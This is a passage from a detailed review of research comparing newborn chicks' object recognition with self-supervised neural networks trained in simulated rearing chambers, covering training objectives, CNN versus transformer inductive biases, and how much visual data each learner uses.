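The low end of that range is not impressive, because untrained CNNs scored between 60.1% and 76.1% depending on their size. The variational autoencoder may therefore have gained little from its training. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that SimCLR and BYOL did at least as well as autoencoders with every split of the probe's data. One plausible reason is that an autoencoder's loss counts every pixel equally. In a white chamber, an autoencoder can get most of the pixels right by reproducing the walls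 and putting a rough shape in the right place, and the details that distinguish object A from object B affect only a few pixels. SimCLR has to tell each image from hundreds of others with the same white walls, so it gains more from those details.

SimCLR's score is also notable because its training never pairs different views of an object as a match. Its alterations (cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring) all operate on a flat picture, so none shows the object from another angle. A probe can still use the resulting representation to classify views from new angles.

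For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained conventionally, on labeled ImageNet images. It did better than all the networks trained in the chamber. With the single-range split, it beat the chicks by 4.9 percentage points, so the task was not trivial even for a network trained on a thousand categories.

### Learning without end-to-end backpropagation

All five networks learn by backpropagation. The program calculates the loss at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, so an adjustment in the first layer depends on an error at the last. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, because they know of no mechanism that would carry such a precise error signal back through every stage. If the networks needed backpropagation to learn from the chamber, their success would be weaker evidence of what a chick's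 brain could learn there.

Pandey and colleagues therefore tried GreedyInfoMax, which divides a CNN into modules and trains each with its own contrastive loss. This loss again pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, so each module learns to preserve as much information about its input as it can. Each module passes its output to the next, but a block between them stops error signals from travelling back.

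GreedyInfoMax networks with 10, 34 and 50 layers all scored well above chance and well above the same networks before training. According to Pandey and colleagues, they matched the chicks even with the single-range split. The result shows that a network can learn the task without sending errors from its output all the way back to its input, although each module contains several layers and errors still travel backwards within it. The experiment doesn't show that local learning is equally efficient, because these networks trained on 80,000 images, eight times as many as the networks with the other five objectives.

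### Matching successive frames

The objectives described so far do not depend on the order of the images. A chick, however, sees one view turn gradually into the next, and this order carries information. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* explains the principle behind learning from it, called slowness. The light reaching each point on the retina changes quickly, but the identity of the object in view usually changes much more slowly. A learner that looks for features that are stable over time should therefore tend to find features of objects and discard changes in lighting or pose.

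Contrastive learning through time applies this idea by replacing SimCLR's altered copies with successive frames. The encoder has to produce similar lists for frames close together in time and different lists for other frames. When the encoder is a vision transformer, Pandey and colleagues call the system ViT-CoT. For frame t, its loss is:

loss = −log { [exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] ÷ Σ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

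Here zₜ is the list for the current frame, and zₜ₊₁ and zₜ₊₂ are the lists for the next two. The function sim measures how alike two lists are. This loss comes from SimCLR, where sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The sum Σ covers the list zₖ for every frame in the batch except the current one, including the next two. The temperature τ, which Pandey and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much differences in similarity matter.

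Suppose a batch contains only the current frame, its two neighbours and two other frames. The neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the current frame, and the others have 0.1 and 0. Dividing by 0.5 doubles each similarity, so the neighbours contribute e^1.8 + e^1.6, or about 11.0. The others contribute e^0.2 + e^0, or about 2.2. The loss is −log(11.0 ÷ 13.2), which is about 0.18.

Now suppose the encoder gives the two other frames a similarity of 0.9 as well. Their contribution rises to about 12.1, and the loss becomes −log(11.0 ÷ 23.1), or about 0.74. This is slightly worse than the loss under collapse, where all the similarities are equal and the loss is −log(2 ÷ 4), or 0.69. Training can lower the loss by making the neighbours more similar to the current frame, the other frames less similar to it, or both.

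The current frame and its two neighbours form a three-frame window, which Pandey and colleagues count as 300 milliseconds at ten frames a second. They chose that length because neurons keep firing for 100 to 400 milliseconds after an image appears, which would allow a brain to associate the image with those that follow. The on-screen object turns about 20 degrees a second, so it turns only about 2 degrees from one frame to the next. In a control with a two-frame window, ViT-CoT did nearly as well.

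ViT-CoT passes the encoder's output through two small extra layers to produce a new list of 128 numbers, and computes the loss on that list. The researchers discard these layers before testing, so the probe uses the encoder's output, which the loss has shaped only indirectly.

Pandey and colleagues first used the time-based loss with a 10-layer CNN, the network that had given SimCLR its best score of 88.9%. They trained it on 80,000 images in their original order, without altered copies, and it scored well above chance with both splits. A much smaller CNN, with four layers, gives clearer evidence of learning. It scored 52.5% before training, close to guessing, and 77.2% afterwards, so most of that ability must have come from training in the chamber. The four ViT-CoT networks, with one to nine layers, matched or exceeded the chicks with the eleven-range split but scored somewhat below the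 CNNs.

### Filling in missing pieces of a video

Pandey and colleagues also trained a video masked autoencoder (VideoMAE) to check that these results did not depend on one transformer method. It receives 16 successive frames and divides them into 512 blocks, each 8 pixels wide, 8 pixels high and two frames long. It hides 90% of the blocks at random, leaving about 51 for the encoder to process. A small decoder is trained to reconstruct the whole clip. The network can fill in a missing block using both the surrounding parts of the frame and the same part of the scene slightly earlier or later.

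VideoMAE did about as well as the chicks, but it scored 15.8 percentage points below ViT-CoT. When Pandey and colleagues repeated the comparison with images 224 pixels wide, the gap shrank to 6.5 points. ViT-CoT performed about equally well at both sizes, so the gap presumably shrank mostly because VideoMAE improved.

The finer images may have helped by making the object's details visible, but the blocks were also smaller relative to the image. Each was now 16 pixels wide, a fourteenth of the image's width instead of an eighth, so a clip contained about three times as many. Even with 90% of them hidden, the encoder saw more separate pieces of the scene, which may also have helped. The experiment does not separate the effect of the finer detail from that of the smaller blocks.

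VideoMAE has the same weakness as the autoencoders because its loss also covers a lot of white wall. In these experiments, models trained to rebuild pixels scored lower than models trained to contrast images, with both single images and video.

### How training on one object can separate two

In a chamber with one object, the time-based loss seems to reward the network for treating views of that object as different things. Slowness is supposed to pick out an object's identity because identity changes less often than the view, but here the identity never changes. Every frame that the loss pushes away from the current one shows the same object, and some show it from the same angle because the object swings back and forth every six seconds. SimCLR has the same problem, since its negatives also come from the single-object chamber.

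The loss never compares A with B, so it cannot teach a network to tell them apart, but it can teach features for describing images. The encoder has to respond to differences between distant frames, such as the object's angle, its size in the image and the position of its parts, in order to push those frames apart. Its response must also change only gradually when the object turns or shifts a little, so that neighbouring frames stay together. Features that meet both requirements are sensitive to shape but tolerate small changes in its appearance. Object B's parts and their arrangement are different, so it should produce a different pattern of responses even though the encoder has never seen it. A probe can then look for a boundary between the two patterns.

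Pandey and colleagues argue more broadly that a network that fits the distribution of views in a three-dimensional environment has to learn implicitly how shapes change from one view to another. Their analysis of the representations fits either explanation. They used t-SNE, which places images on a flat map so that images with similar representations lie close together, without using any labels. The representations of a 10-layer SimCLR network were organised by object, viewpoint and the agent's distance from the object. In ViT-CoT, too, the map reflected viewing position as well as identity. These networks therefore kept information about the viewpoint as well as the object.

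Another experiment suggests that the useful features are fairly general. Networks trained on video from an adult's head camera, which contained neither A nor B, recognised the two objects about as well as networks trained in the chamber. A network can evidently do well on this test without learning anything specific to the imprinted object. It is therefore less surprising that one object is enough, but "recognising the imprinted object" overstates what the probe measures.

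A chick has to favour the object it knows, and Pandey and colleagues built a test that requires the same of a network. They froze each trained encoder and attached a decoder, which learned to rebuild images of the imprinted object from the encoder's output. The decoder trained on the same images as the encoder, without labels or any images of object B. The encoder and decoder were then tested on new images of both objects, and a smaller rebuilding error for the imprinted object counted as recognising it.

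In their 2023 study, Pandey and colleagues reported that ViT-CoT chose correctly in 62.1% of 576 comparisons, which is clearly better than chance but below the 69% that the chicks scored on new views. The following year, they compared average errors instead. The CNN trained through time and three of the four ViT-CoT networks reproduced the imprinted object more accurately than the other one, while the largest ViT-CoT showed no reliable difference. The differences were small. For the CNN, the reported statistics imply that the errors for the two objects differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

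Some of this preference may come from the decoder. It was trained only to draw object A, so it might draw A better than B even if the encoder had learned very little. Running the same test with an untrained encoder would show how much the encoder's training contributes. Still, the result answers the objection that the networks succeed only because a classifier receives labelled examples of both objects.

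### Chicks raised with fast or jerky objects

Networks can solve the task with or without temporal information, so their scores alone cannot show whether chicks use it. The evidence for that comes from rearing experiments in which researchers changed how the object moved.

In *The development of newborn object recognition in fast and slow visual worlds* (2016), Wood and Wood raised chicks for a week with an object that rotated at a slow, medium or fast speed. Chicks raised with slow rotation learned to recognise the object from new angles. Chicks raised with fast rotation learned to recognise it from the views they had seen, but not from new angles or at new speeds. Both groups had the same week with the object, so the fast group did not simply have less time to learn. Pandey and colleagues cite this work alongside a later study of faces, and conclude that an object moving too quickly produces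 a representation distorted in the direction of its motion.

Other experiments disrupted the smoothness of the object's motion. In Wood's *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* (2016), chicks developed object recognition when the object moved smoothly, but were impaired when it did not, even on simple tests of colour and shape. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience* (Wood and Wood, 2018), chicks raised with a smoothly moving object could tell it from others and recognise it from different viewpoints. Chicks raised with an object that moved non-smoothly were worse at both.

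Changing the motion can also change which images a chick sees, so the cleanest design keeps the images the same and changes only how they are grouped. In one such experiment, the laboratory showed one group of chicks photographs of real objects in sequences, each made up of different views of a single object. A second group saw the same photographs with the objects jumbled together. The first group learned to recognise the images, but most of the second group did not, even after more than 100 hours with them. A learner that treated every image separately would have had the same input in both cases.

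These experiments make a good case that chicks learn from the order of what they see, but "requires" may be too strong. In the 2015 experiment, the animation was far from smooth, with three images of an object changing once a second, yet the chicks chose correctly in 59% of trials. Wood and Wood noted that this sparse animation interrupted the object's natural stability over time. The chicks' own movements may have partly made up for this, since the object still grows gradually on the retina as a chick walks towards it. The loss of selectivity and tolerance reported in 2018 also need not mean that the chicks had none.

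One report claimed that chicks with equal experience of slowly and quickly rotating objects preferred the slow ones, which might suggest that they are predisposed to learn from slow motion. Lemaire (2020), working outside the laboratory, tried to repeat this with newborn chicks in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*. The chicks showed no significant preference between speeds when the object was a rotating blue cube. They strongly preferred the fast object when shown "digital embryos", rounded computer-generated shapes like those in the earlier report.

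Lemaire then considered whether the screens could explain the disagreement. Birds see rapid changes better than people do, so an animation that looks continuous to a person may flicker or jump for a chick. When he lowered the rate from 120 frames a second to 24, the chicks still preferred the fast objects, now including the cube. His experiments measured what inexperienced chicks approach, while the rearing studies measured what chicks recognise after a week. His results undermine the claim about preference but don't refute the claim about learning, because a chick could prefer fast objects and still learn more from slow ones. The laboratory's "smooth" animations in the rearing studies also ran at 24 frames a second, so they may have looked less smooth to the chicks than to the experimenters.

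The obvious next step is to train networks in the same fast and scrambled worlds. In their 2024 paper, Pandey and colleagues simulated only the four rearing conditions from 2013, and they listed the fast-motion and smoothness studies among those that future models should be tested on. In a related project on human infants, *Learning from infant perspective*, researchers at Indiana University found that videos from infants' head cameras naturally progress from slow to fast as the child develops, and that networks trained in this order later recognised objects better. However, they were testing the order of a long and varied course of training, not the effect of a single object spinning too quickly.

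It isn't obvious how a network trained through time would respond to fast rotation. If the object turned ten times as fast as in the 2013 experiment, the next two frames would show it turned by about 20 and 40 degrees instead of 2 and 4. Training would then push the network to form similar representations of views that look quite different. If it succeeded, it might become more tolerant of new angles, whereas the chicks became less tolerant. It might instead fail and learn little about the object, which would resemble what happened to the chicks.

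Scrambled motion gives a clearer prediction. SimCLR doesn't use the order of its training images, so shuffling a fixed set of them should barely change its score. A network trained on sequences in time would lose the gradual changes it learns from and should do worse, as the chicks did.

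## What is built into the network before training

Before a network sees its first image, researchers choose its training objective and its architecture, which is the plan of how its units connect. Pandey and colleagues compared CNNs of several depths with ViTs to see how much of the networks' success came from their architecture and how much from learning in the chamber.

### What convolution assumes

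A filter in a CNN is a small grid of weights. A filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights for a colour image, nine for each colour. The network slides the filter across the image and calculates a weighted sum at every position. A unit connected to every pixel of a 64 by 64 colour image would need 12,288 weights.

The small filter reflects an assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The same filter is used everywhere on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting on the left of the image is also worth detecting on the right, so the network doesn't have to learn the pattern twice. The layers are stacked on the assumption that small features build larger ones. After three layers of such filters, a unit responds to a region seven pixels wide.

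None of these assumptions is about rotation. If an object moves sideways in the image, the filters' responses move with it, but if it turns to show another side, the responses can change completely. Convolution should therefore help most with the image shifts caused by the agent's own movements, and less directly with objects seen from new ranges of viewpoints.

### What a transformer has to learn

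A ViT assumes much less about which parts of an image are related. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and each layer updates every patch's list by mixing in information from the others. For patch i, the share that comes from patch j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The network obtains the lists q and k by multiplying the patches' lists by two tables of adjustable weights, and qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the two lists match. The sum covers every patch m, so the shares for each patch add up to one. Working versions also divide qᵢ · kⱼ by a constant. An attention head is the part of a layer that calculates one such set of shares, and a layer can have several.

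In a convolution, the weight that position i gives to position j is zero if j is outside the filter, and otherwise depends only on the distance and direction from i to j. Attention does not favour neighbouring patches before training. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the initial attention weights of a ViT that cuts each image into 64 patches, as the chick studies' ViTs do, and found them nearly equal, with little spatial pattern (*Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers*). They also cite a proof that attention layers can reproduce any convolutional layer. A ViT can therefore come to work like a CNN, but it has to learn from its training images that neighbouring patches are related.

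### Networks with random weights

A CNN's structure and a labelled probe can solve part of the task without any learning in the chamber. Pandey and colleagues tested untrained networks with 10, 14, 18 and 34 layers, and the scores rose with depth, from 60.1% to 76.1%. The correlation between depth and score was 0.91, though it covers only four depths. An untrained CNN with four layers scored only 52.5%, so the probe could not have produced these scores with just any network.

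Zheng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why random filters are useful. A three-by-three filter consists of nine numbers, so a weighted combination of nine independent random filters can reproduce it exactly. If a layer has enough random filters for the variety in its input, a network that learns only how to combine their outputs can do as well as one that also learns the filters. The proof doesn't cover the untrained CNNs, because only the probe learned a combination, and only at the last layer, but it suggests why random filters can preserve so much useful information.

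Untrained CNNs have done well in other comparisons with animals. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* reports tests of an untrained CNN, VGG-16, on shifted, resized and rotated objects. Some of these objects came from the rat research that supplied Wood's two objects. The network's pattern of accuracy became more like the rats' from layer to layer. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier work by the same group that found face-selective units in a network with random weights.

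### Whether structure and learning trade off

Training helped nearly all the CNNs, especially the small ones. The table lists the networks for which Pandey and colleagues report either both scores or the gain. A residual block is a group of layers with a shortcut around them.

| Network and objective | Residual blocks | Adjustable weights | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
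| 4 layers, trained through time | 1 | 2.9 million | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 2 | 7.6 million | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 4 | 21.5 million | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a network with more built-in spatial structure already fits its environment fairly well before training, so it needs to learn less than a smaller network to reach a similar fit.

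Part of this pattern could be arithmetic. The gain is the trained score minus the untrained score, so if training brings every network to about the same level, those that started lowest gain most. For example, networks that started at 60%, 65%, 70% and 76% and all finished at 82% would gain 22, 17, 12 and 6 points, regardless of why they reached the same score.

The 34-layer network finished 8.6 points below the 10-layer network, so it had not reached the highest score possible on the task. Networks that do reach that limit could finish with similar scores, because the remaining images are too hard for any of them. Training removed 72% of the 10-layer network's errors but only 18% of the 34-layer network's.

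The same figures do not fit the authors' interpretation well, because deeper networks tended to score lower after training under every objective. If they had merely needed to learn less, they should have finished level with the others. They may have learned less from the chamber, or learned things that did not help with this test. A shortage of images was probably not the cause, because the smaller networks still gained more when the researchers varied the training set from 5,000 to 80,000 images.

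Depth may not be the cause either. The researchers changed the size of the CNNs partly by removing residual blocks. In the standard design, each block after the first halves the width and height of the grid of responses, so a network with two blocks keeps more detail about where things are than a network with four. With images only 64 pixels wide, this could matter more than the number of layers. Only the 18-layer and 34-layer networks have the same number of blocks, but they also differ in their number of weights.

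The 4-layer network doesn't fully fit the trade-off. It had the least useful structure at the start, yet it gained less from training than the 10-layer network. But the two had different training objectives, so their gains are not strictly comparable.

An untrained network's score also does not measure everything built into it. The 4-layer CNN started near chance, but it applied the same filters across the whole image throughout training, so it could use what it learned in one part of the image everywhere else. Its gain came from learning within a convolutional structure. To test whether a network could succeed without that structure, the researchers had to replace it.

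### Transformers against convolutional networks

Pandey and colleagues built ViTs with 1, 3, 6 or 9 layers and gave each layer as many attention heads as the network had layers. The smallest has 5.8 million adjustable weights and the largest 59.4 million. Before training, all four scored about the same despite this tenfold difference in size. This supports the researchers' view that the extra layers in the untrained CNNs helped by adding spatial structure rather than just more weights.

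All four ViTs improved greatly when trained through time. In the 2023 study, the three larger ones did about equally well and the smallest did worse. To find out why, Pandey and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated each attention head. In the network with three heads, one head responded mainly to the background and another mainly to the object. They concluded that the smallest network did worse because its only head had to cover everything. But that network also had only one layer, so its lack of depth could equally be the cause.

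Under the same time-based objective, the 10-layer CNN outscored ViT-CoT by 7.3 percentage points. It outscored VideoMAE, the transformer that fills in missing pieces of video, by 19.6 points. The size of the CNN's lead may depend on which ViT it is compared with. ViT-CoT outscored VideoMAE by 15.8 points, so if both figures refer to the same VideoMAE, the CNN would be only 3.8 points ahead of ViT-CoT.

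Pandey and colleagues suggest that the CNN's inductive bias might explain its lead, but say that only further experiments could identify the source. The CNN also trained on batches of 512 images, while the ViTs trained on batches of 128. In contrastive learning, a larger batch often helps because the network has more frames to tell apart at each step. But the smaller batches gave the ViTs about four times as many weight updates over the same 100 passes through the data. Nobody has reported a comparison with equal batch sizes, so the 7.3-point difference is between two complete training set-ups rather than the designs alone.

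Earlier comparisons of CNNs and ViTs had the same problem. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how the paper that introduced the ViT attributed the model's poor results on smaller datasets to its lack of built-in spatial assumptions. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, the ViT overtook CNNs. Other researchers then used better training methods to make ViTs work with less data, and CNNs trained with modern methods caught up with the large ViTs. Some of the apparent difference between the architectures therefore came from how they were trained.

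### What "generic" means

Pandey and colleagues describe the ViT as a generic learning system with "no hardcoded knowledge of objects or space". The claim about objects seems right, because nothing in the network represents an object, an edge or a surface before training, but the claim about space is too strong.

A ViT's first step is a convolution. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes how a single filter bank, as wide as a patch, moves across the image one patch at a time and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In the chick studies, each patch contains 192 colour values (8 by 8 pixels in three colours). The ViT combines these values before it relates the patch to anything else, and it uses the same weights for every patch. Like a CNN, it therefore has the built-in assumptions that pixels within a patch belong together and that the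 same filters suit the whole image. Its design does not specify how the patches relate to one another.

The position codes also let a ViT distinguish patches that have similar colours or textures (*Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10*, 2025). This is especially useful in a white chamber, where many patches look alike. The codes start out random, but each one always marks the same place in the image, which gives the network a fixed frame for learning the layout.

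People also chose the training settings and the time-based loss, which assumes that successive frames belong together. The researchers took many of the settings from earlier studies, which had found that they worked well on other data. With a badly chosen learning rate, a network might have failed even when trained on the same images from the chamber.

The word "generic" is easier to defend if it means that the same design suits many kinds of data. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way when describing transformers as having "generic inductive biases" that help with both language and vision. A generic learner in this sense still favours some solutions over others. Its success in the chamber shows that a learner can form representations that separate A from B without the full spatial structure of a CNN or any built-in idea of an object,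 but not that it can do so without any built-in assumptions.

### How much the starting weights matter

Recent work shows that a ViT trained on little data can depend heavily on its starting weights. Zheng and colleagues left the architecture unchanged but set the starting weights so that each attention head attended mostly to a patch at one fixed offset, such as the patch immediately to the right. Together, the heads initially worked roughly like a convolution, but training could still change them freely.

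They trained a small ViT on labeled photographs from both the usual random start and this structured one. The structured start raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on datasets of about 50,000 images and by at least 8 points on datasets of about 5,000, including a rise from 26.6% to 50.8% on photographs of pets. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, the gain was only 0.05 points. Built-in locality therefore helped most when the network had few images to learn it from.

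Other methods have produced similar benefits. *IBiT* (2025) uses learned masks to make attention behave more like convolution, and reports much better accuracy on small datasets. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports that another choice of starting weights worked better than the usual one on four small datasets.

A bias that has nothing to do with space can also help. Shinnick and colleagues trained ViTs to fill in missing symbols in strings of nested brackets, which have no two-dimensional structure, before training them on photographs as usual. The bracket training raised accuracy from 60.5% to 66.5% on STL-10, one of the small datasets that Zheng and colleagues also used. On ImageNet, it took up 1% of the training budget and added 1.7 percentage points. It mainly changed the later layers, whereas ordinary training on images matters most in the early ones. Shinnick and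 colleagues think that the networks learned general ways of tracking relations between distant items, which helped them learn from images.

The chick studies are hard to place on this scale. Their 80,000 images would make a medium-sized dataset, but all of them show one object in one white chamber, so they vary far less than 80,000 photographs would. The photograph studies also trained networks with labels to sort many categories, while ViT-CoT learns without labels and then has to tell two objects apart. The random start may have lowered the ViTs' scores by several points or hardly at all.

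Researchers could find out by giving ViT-CoT the convolution-like initialization and changing nothing else. If it then caught up with the CNN, the missing assumption about neighbouring patches would be a likely reason for the gap. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) points out that training may not preserve the convolution-like structure, because it exists only in adjustable weights. A CNN keeps its small, shared filters however long it trains.

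## How much data each learner uses

A researcher who calls a network "data hungry" may mean that it needs many different objects, many different views, many hours of experience or a great deal of training. These quantities usually grow together in collections of web photographs, so the distinction hardly matters there. In the rearing chamber, a chick with only one object can keep seeing more views of it all week, so its views and hours of experience increase while the number of objects stays at one.

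The number of objects is easy to match. Each chick saw one object in its first week, and each encoder trained on images of one object. If data hunger means needing experience with many kinds of object, the chamber experiments are direct evidence against it, although the labelled probe later trains on two objects. To compare the other quantities, researchers have to estimate how many images a chick's visual experience amounts to.

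### A chick's week in images

Pandey and colleagues base their conversion on research suggesting that the brain predicts what it will see next and corrects the prediction about every 100 milliseconds. If each correction counts as one training image, an animal receives ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Pandey and colleagues assume that newborns sleep half the time, which gives about 430,000 images in the first day and 3 million in the first week. Lee and colleagues made the same calculation in 2021 without allowing for sleep and got 864,000 a day.

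Pandey and colleagues equate their 80,000 training images with about four hours of visual experience, but a chick would be asleep for half of that time. At ten images a second, 80,000 images would last 2.2 hours, and the 10,000 images used to train most of the CNNs in the first experiment would last 17 minutes. Both sets are a small fraction of what a chick sees in a week.

The rate of ten images a second is uncertain because it corresponds to the alpha rhythm, which originates in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, and birds don't have those layers. But the result would hold even if a chick learned from only one image a second. Its first week would still contain about 300,000 images, almost four times as many as the networks' largest training set.

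Many of the chick's 3 million images would be nearly identical, because a chick that stands still keeps seeing much the same view. The object on the screen also repeats its movement every six seconds. A chick that was awake for half the week could have seen this movement about 50,000 times, while the agent's 80,000 images cover about 1,300 repetitions. The chick's images also include blank walls and food, whereas the agent's camera mostly stayed on the object. The numbers of useful, distinct views may therefore differ much less than the total numbers of images do.

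The total also leaves out any training from retinal waves before hatching. In their 2026 simulations, Pandey and colleagues used 10,000 to 160,000 wave images, and the networks became more sensitive to line orientation and shape as the number of images increased.

### A hundred passes over the same images

These comparisons count each recorded image once, but the networks trained on every image many times. The table compares the chick's first week with several of the networks. A presentation is one image going through the network once during training. The numbers of images and passes are published, and the other figures are calculated.

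| Learner | Recorded images | Duration at ten a second | Passes | Presentations | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chick, first week | about 3 million | 84 hours awake | 1 | about 3 million | unknown |
| 18-layer CNN, SimCLR (2021) | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 500 | 5 million | about 10,000 |
| 18-layer CNN, SimCLR (2024) | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | 1 million | about 2,000 |
| 10-layer CNN, trained through time | 80,000 | 2.2 hours | 100 | 8 million | about 16,000 |
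| ViT-CoT | 80,000 | 2.2 hours | 100 | 8 million | about 63,000 |
| GreedyInfoMax | 80,000 | 2.2 hours | 100 | 8 million | about 250,000 |

The networks trained through time received 8 million image presentations, over two and a half times as many as the chick received in its first week. A chick would need more than 18 days to receive that many, longer than the two-week experiment. Pandey and colleagues compare only the recorded images with the chick's experience, so their figure of four hours understates how much data these networks used.

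This objection doesn't apply to every network. The CNNs in the 2024 study's first experiment had a million presentations, about a third of the chick's total, and all five learning objectives worked. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, so its count should perhaps be 2 million, which is still below the chick's 3 million. The networks that exceed the chick's total by the most are those that learn from time or without end-to-end backpropagation, which Pandey and colleagues consider more biologically plausible.

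Chicks may also reuse their experience. The conversion treats sleep as time without input, but during sleep brains can replay patterns of activity from waking hours. If a chick replayed its views at their original speed throughout its sleep, its weekly total would double to 6 million, still less than 8 million. Faster replay could bring it to 8 million. Pandey and colleagues don't discuss replay. It would be comparable to a network's extra passes only if it involved views of the object.

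Another reply is that we should count changes to the learner rather than image presentations. A network changes its weights once per batch, so ViT-CoT made about 63,000 changes. If a chick's brain changes its connections every 100 milliseconds while the chick is awake, it makes about 3 million changes in a week, nearly 50 times as many. By this measure, ViT-CoT would have had much less training than the chick, even though it had more when measured in images. There is no agreed way to convert between the two measures. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 and 2024 papers that the field has no established way to compare numbers of training images across animals and machines, so they matched the environment instead.

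A network also presumably learns less from an image on the hundredth pass than on the first, so 8 million presentations of 80,000 images are not equivalent to 8 million new images. Researchers could avoid most of these conversions by training a network on 3 million images once each, in their original order. The network would then get about as much input as a chick gets in a week.

### How scores change with more images

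A data-hungry network should do badly with few images and improve as it gets more. Pandey and colleagues tested this by training their best performer, the 10-layer SimCLR network, on sets of up to 80,000 images. Its score rose with the number of images and levelled off at around 20,000, which is about 33 minutes of a chick's waking life. They interpret the plateau as the point where the network had fitted the views in its environment as well as it could.

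The chamber or the test might also explain the plateau. The chamber was a small white room with one object, so most images after the first 20,000 may be near-copies of earlier ones. Or the network may have kept learning things that do not help separate object A from object B. In either case, the curve shows how many images this network needed for this test, but not how many it could use.

The autoencoder did no better with more images and scored lower than SimCLR, which shows that its training goal could not make use of the extra views. In one sense it needed the least data of the networks, but needing more data is a fault only if another learner reaches the same score with less.

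Pandey and colleagues tested ViT-CoT untrained and after training on 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000 images. The networks with three, six and nine layers improved at almost the same rate, although the largest of the three has more than three times as many adjustable weights as the smallest. Pandey and colleagues conclude that larger ViTs do not need more training data than smaller ones in this environment. This result is useful because a network with 59 million weights might have needed far more than a few thousand similar images.

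The curve is too coarse to show where the ViTs stopped improving. They improved between 10,000 and 80,000 images, but the whole gain could have come by 20,000, where the CNN levelled off. The curve also does not show how many images a ViT needs to match a CNN. With 80,000 images and the same time-based objective, the ViTs still scored below the CNN, so ViTs may need more data than CNNs even if neither needs more than a chick.

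The number of passes makes both curves harder to interpret. The 2023 paper gives 100 passes as the setting for ViT-CoT. If Pandey and colleagues used that setting for every amount of data, a ViT trained on 1,250 images updated its weights only about 1,000 times, compared with about 63,000 times for one trained on 80,000 images. The first network might have scored lower because it had too few distinct views or because its training ended too soon. Training it for 6,400 passes would give both networks the same number of image presentations. If its score then matched the second network's, that would mean the ViT needs a lot of training but few distinct views.

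### Networks trained on everyday video

Pandey and colleagues also changed the content of the training images while keeping their number the same. They repeated many of their experiments with video from UT Ego, a collection that graduate students recorded with head-mounted cameras during daily life. They trained the networks on one video, which lasts about four hours and shows many objects and places, and then ran the same test with objects A and B.

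Pandey and colleagues describe the networks trained on everyday video and those trained in the chamber as performing similarly. Seven of the 11 network types did better after training on everyday video: the autoencoder, the variational autoencoder, both CNNs trained through time and the three larger ViT-CoTs. SimCLR and the smallest ViT-CoT did better after training in the chamber. BYOL and Barlow Twins showed no reliable difference.

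"Similar" is a fair description of the networks as a whole, but five of the six kinds trained through time did better with everyday video. Pandey and colleagues propose these networks, the space-time fitters, as models of newborn vision. SimCLR may be an exception because everyday video is varied enough for it to tell many images apart by their colours or settings, without learning much about shape. In the white chamber, it has little to use except the object and its position.

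Pandey and colleagues think the result supports their hypothesis that a network learns about shape by fitting many views of a three-dimensional scene, even a plain one. If they are right, the number of views matters more than the number of objects.

A simpler explanation is that the test is easy. If almost any decent training produces features that can separate these two objects, the test can't show how much better one kind of visual input is than another.

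The 4-layer CNN needed training to do much better than chance, so the test isn't trivial. The results are good evidence that one object in a white room is enough to learn some useful features, but weak evidence that the room is nearly as good for learning as everyday life. A harder test, with dozens of objects against cluttered backgrounds, would help to show whether it is. If the networks trained on everyday video did much better on that test, the present one would have been too easy to reveal the difference.

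Research on children's visual experience gives some reason to expect such a gap. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that self-supervised networks trained on video from children's head cameras remain far from human abilities and do much worse than similar networks trained on curated collections such as ImageNet. The criticism that networks need too much data therefore still applies to harder tasks, where a network has to deal with blur, clutter and objects that hide one another.

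Aw and colleagues then built a network that did much better with the same sort of footage. It receives one complete video frame and about 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and learns to fill in the rest. The researchers can get the trained network to pick out an object without a labelled probe by shifting one small patch of the object in the input and calculating which other parts of the predicted image move with that patch.

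The new network was trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, equivalent to about three months of waking experience. It came close to or matched specialised networks trained with labels on several tests of motion, depth and object boundaries. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child performed similarly on most tasks. V-JEPA2, another self-supervised video network, did nearly perfectly on most of a short test of physical reasoning when trained on its usual data, but not when trained on the children's video. The new network, trained on the children's video, succeeded on that test.

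How much data a network needs therefore depends heavily on its learning goal, as the curves for SimCLR and the autoencoder also suggest. No single type of goal is best in every setting, though, since the network of Aw and colleagues learns by rebuilding pixels, as the weaker networks in the chamber did. Aw and colleagues compared their network mainly with other networks, so their results do not show that it learns as efficiently as a child. The figures of 868 hours of footage and 80,000 chamber images also do not count how often a network goes over the same material.

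### How quickly a chick learns

The chicks have no learning curve to compare with the networks' curves, because Wood raised them with the object for a week before testing them. They may have needed less experience than that, and might have recognised the object from new angles after a day, or even two hours. If two hours were enough, a network trained on 8 million presentations would seem to need far more data than a chick, which receives only 72,000 images in two waking hours.

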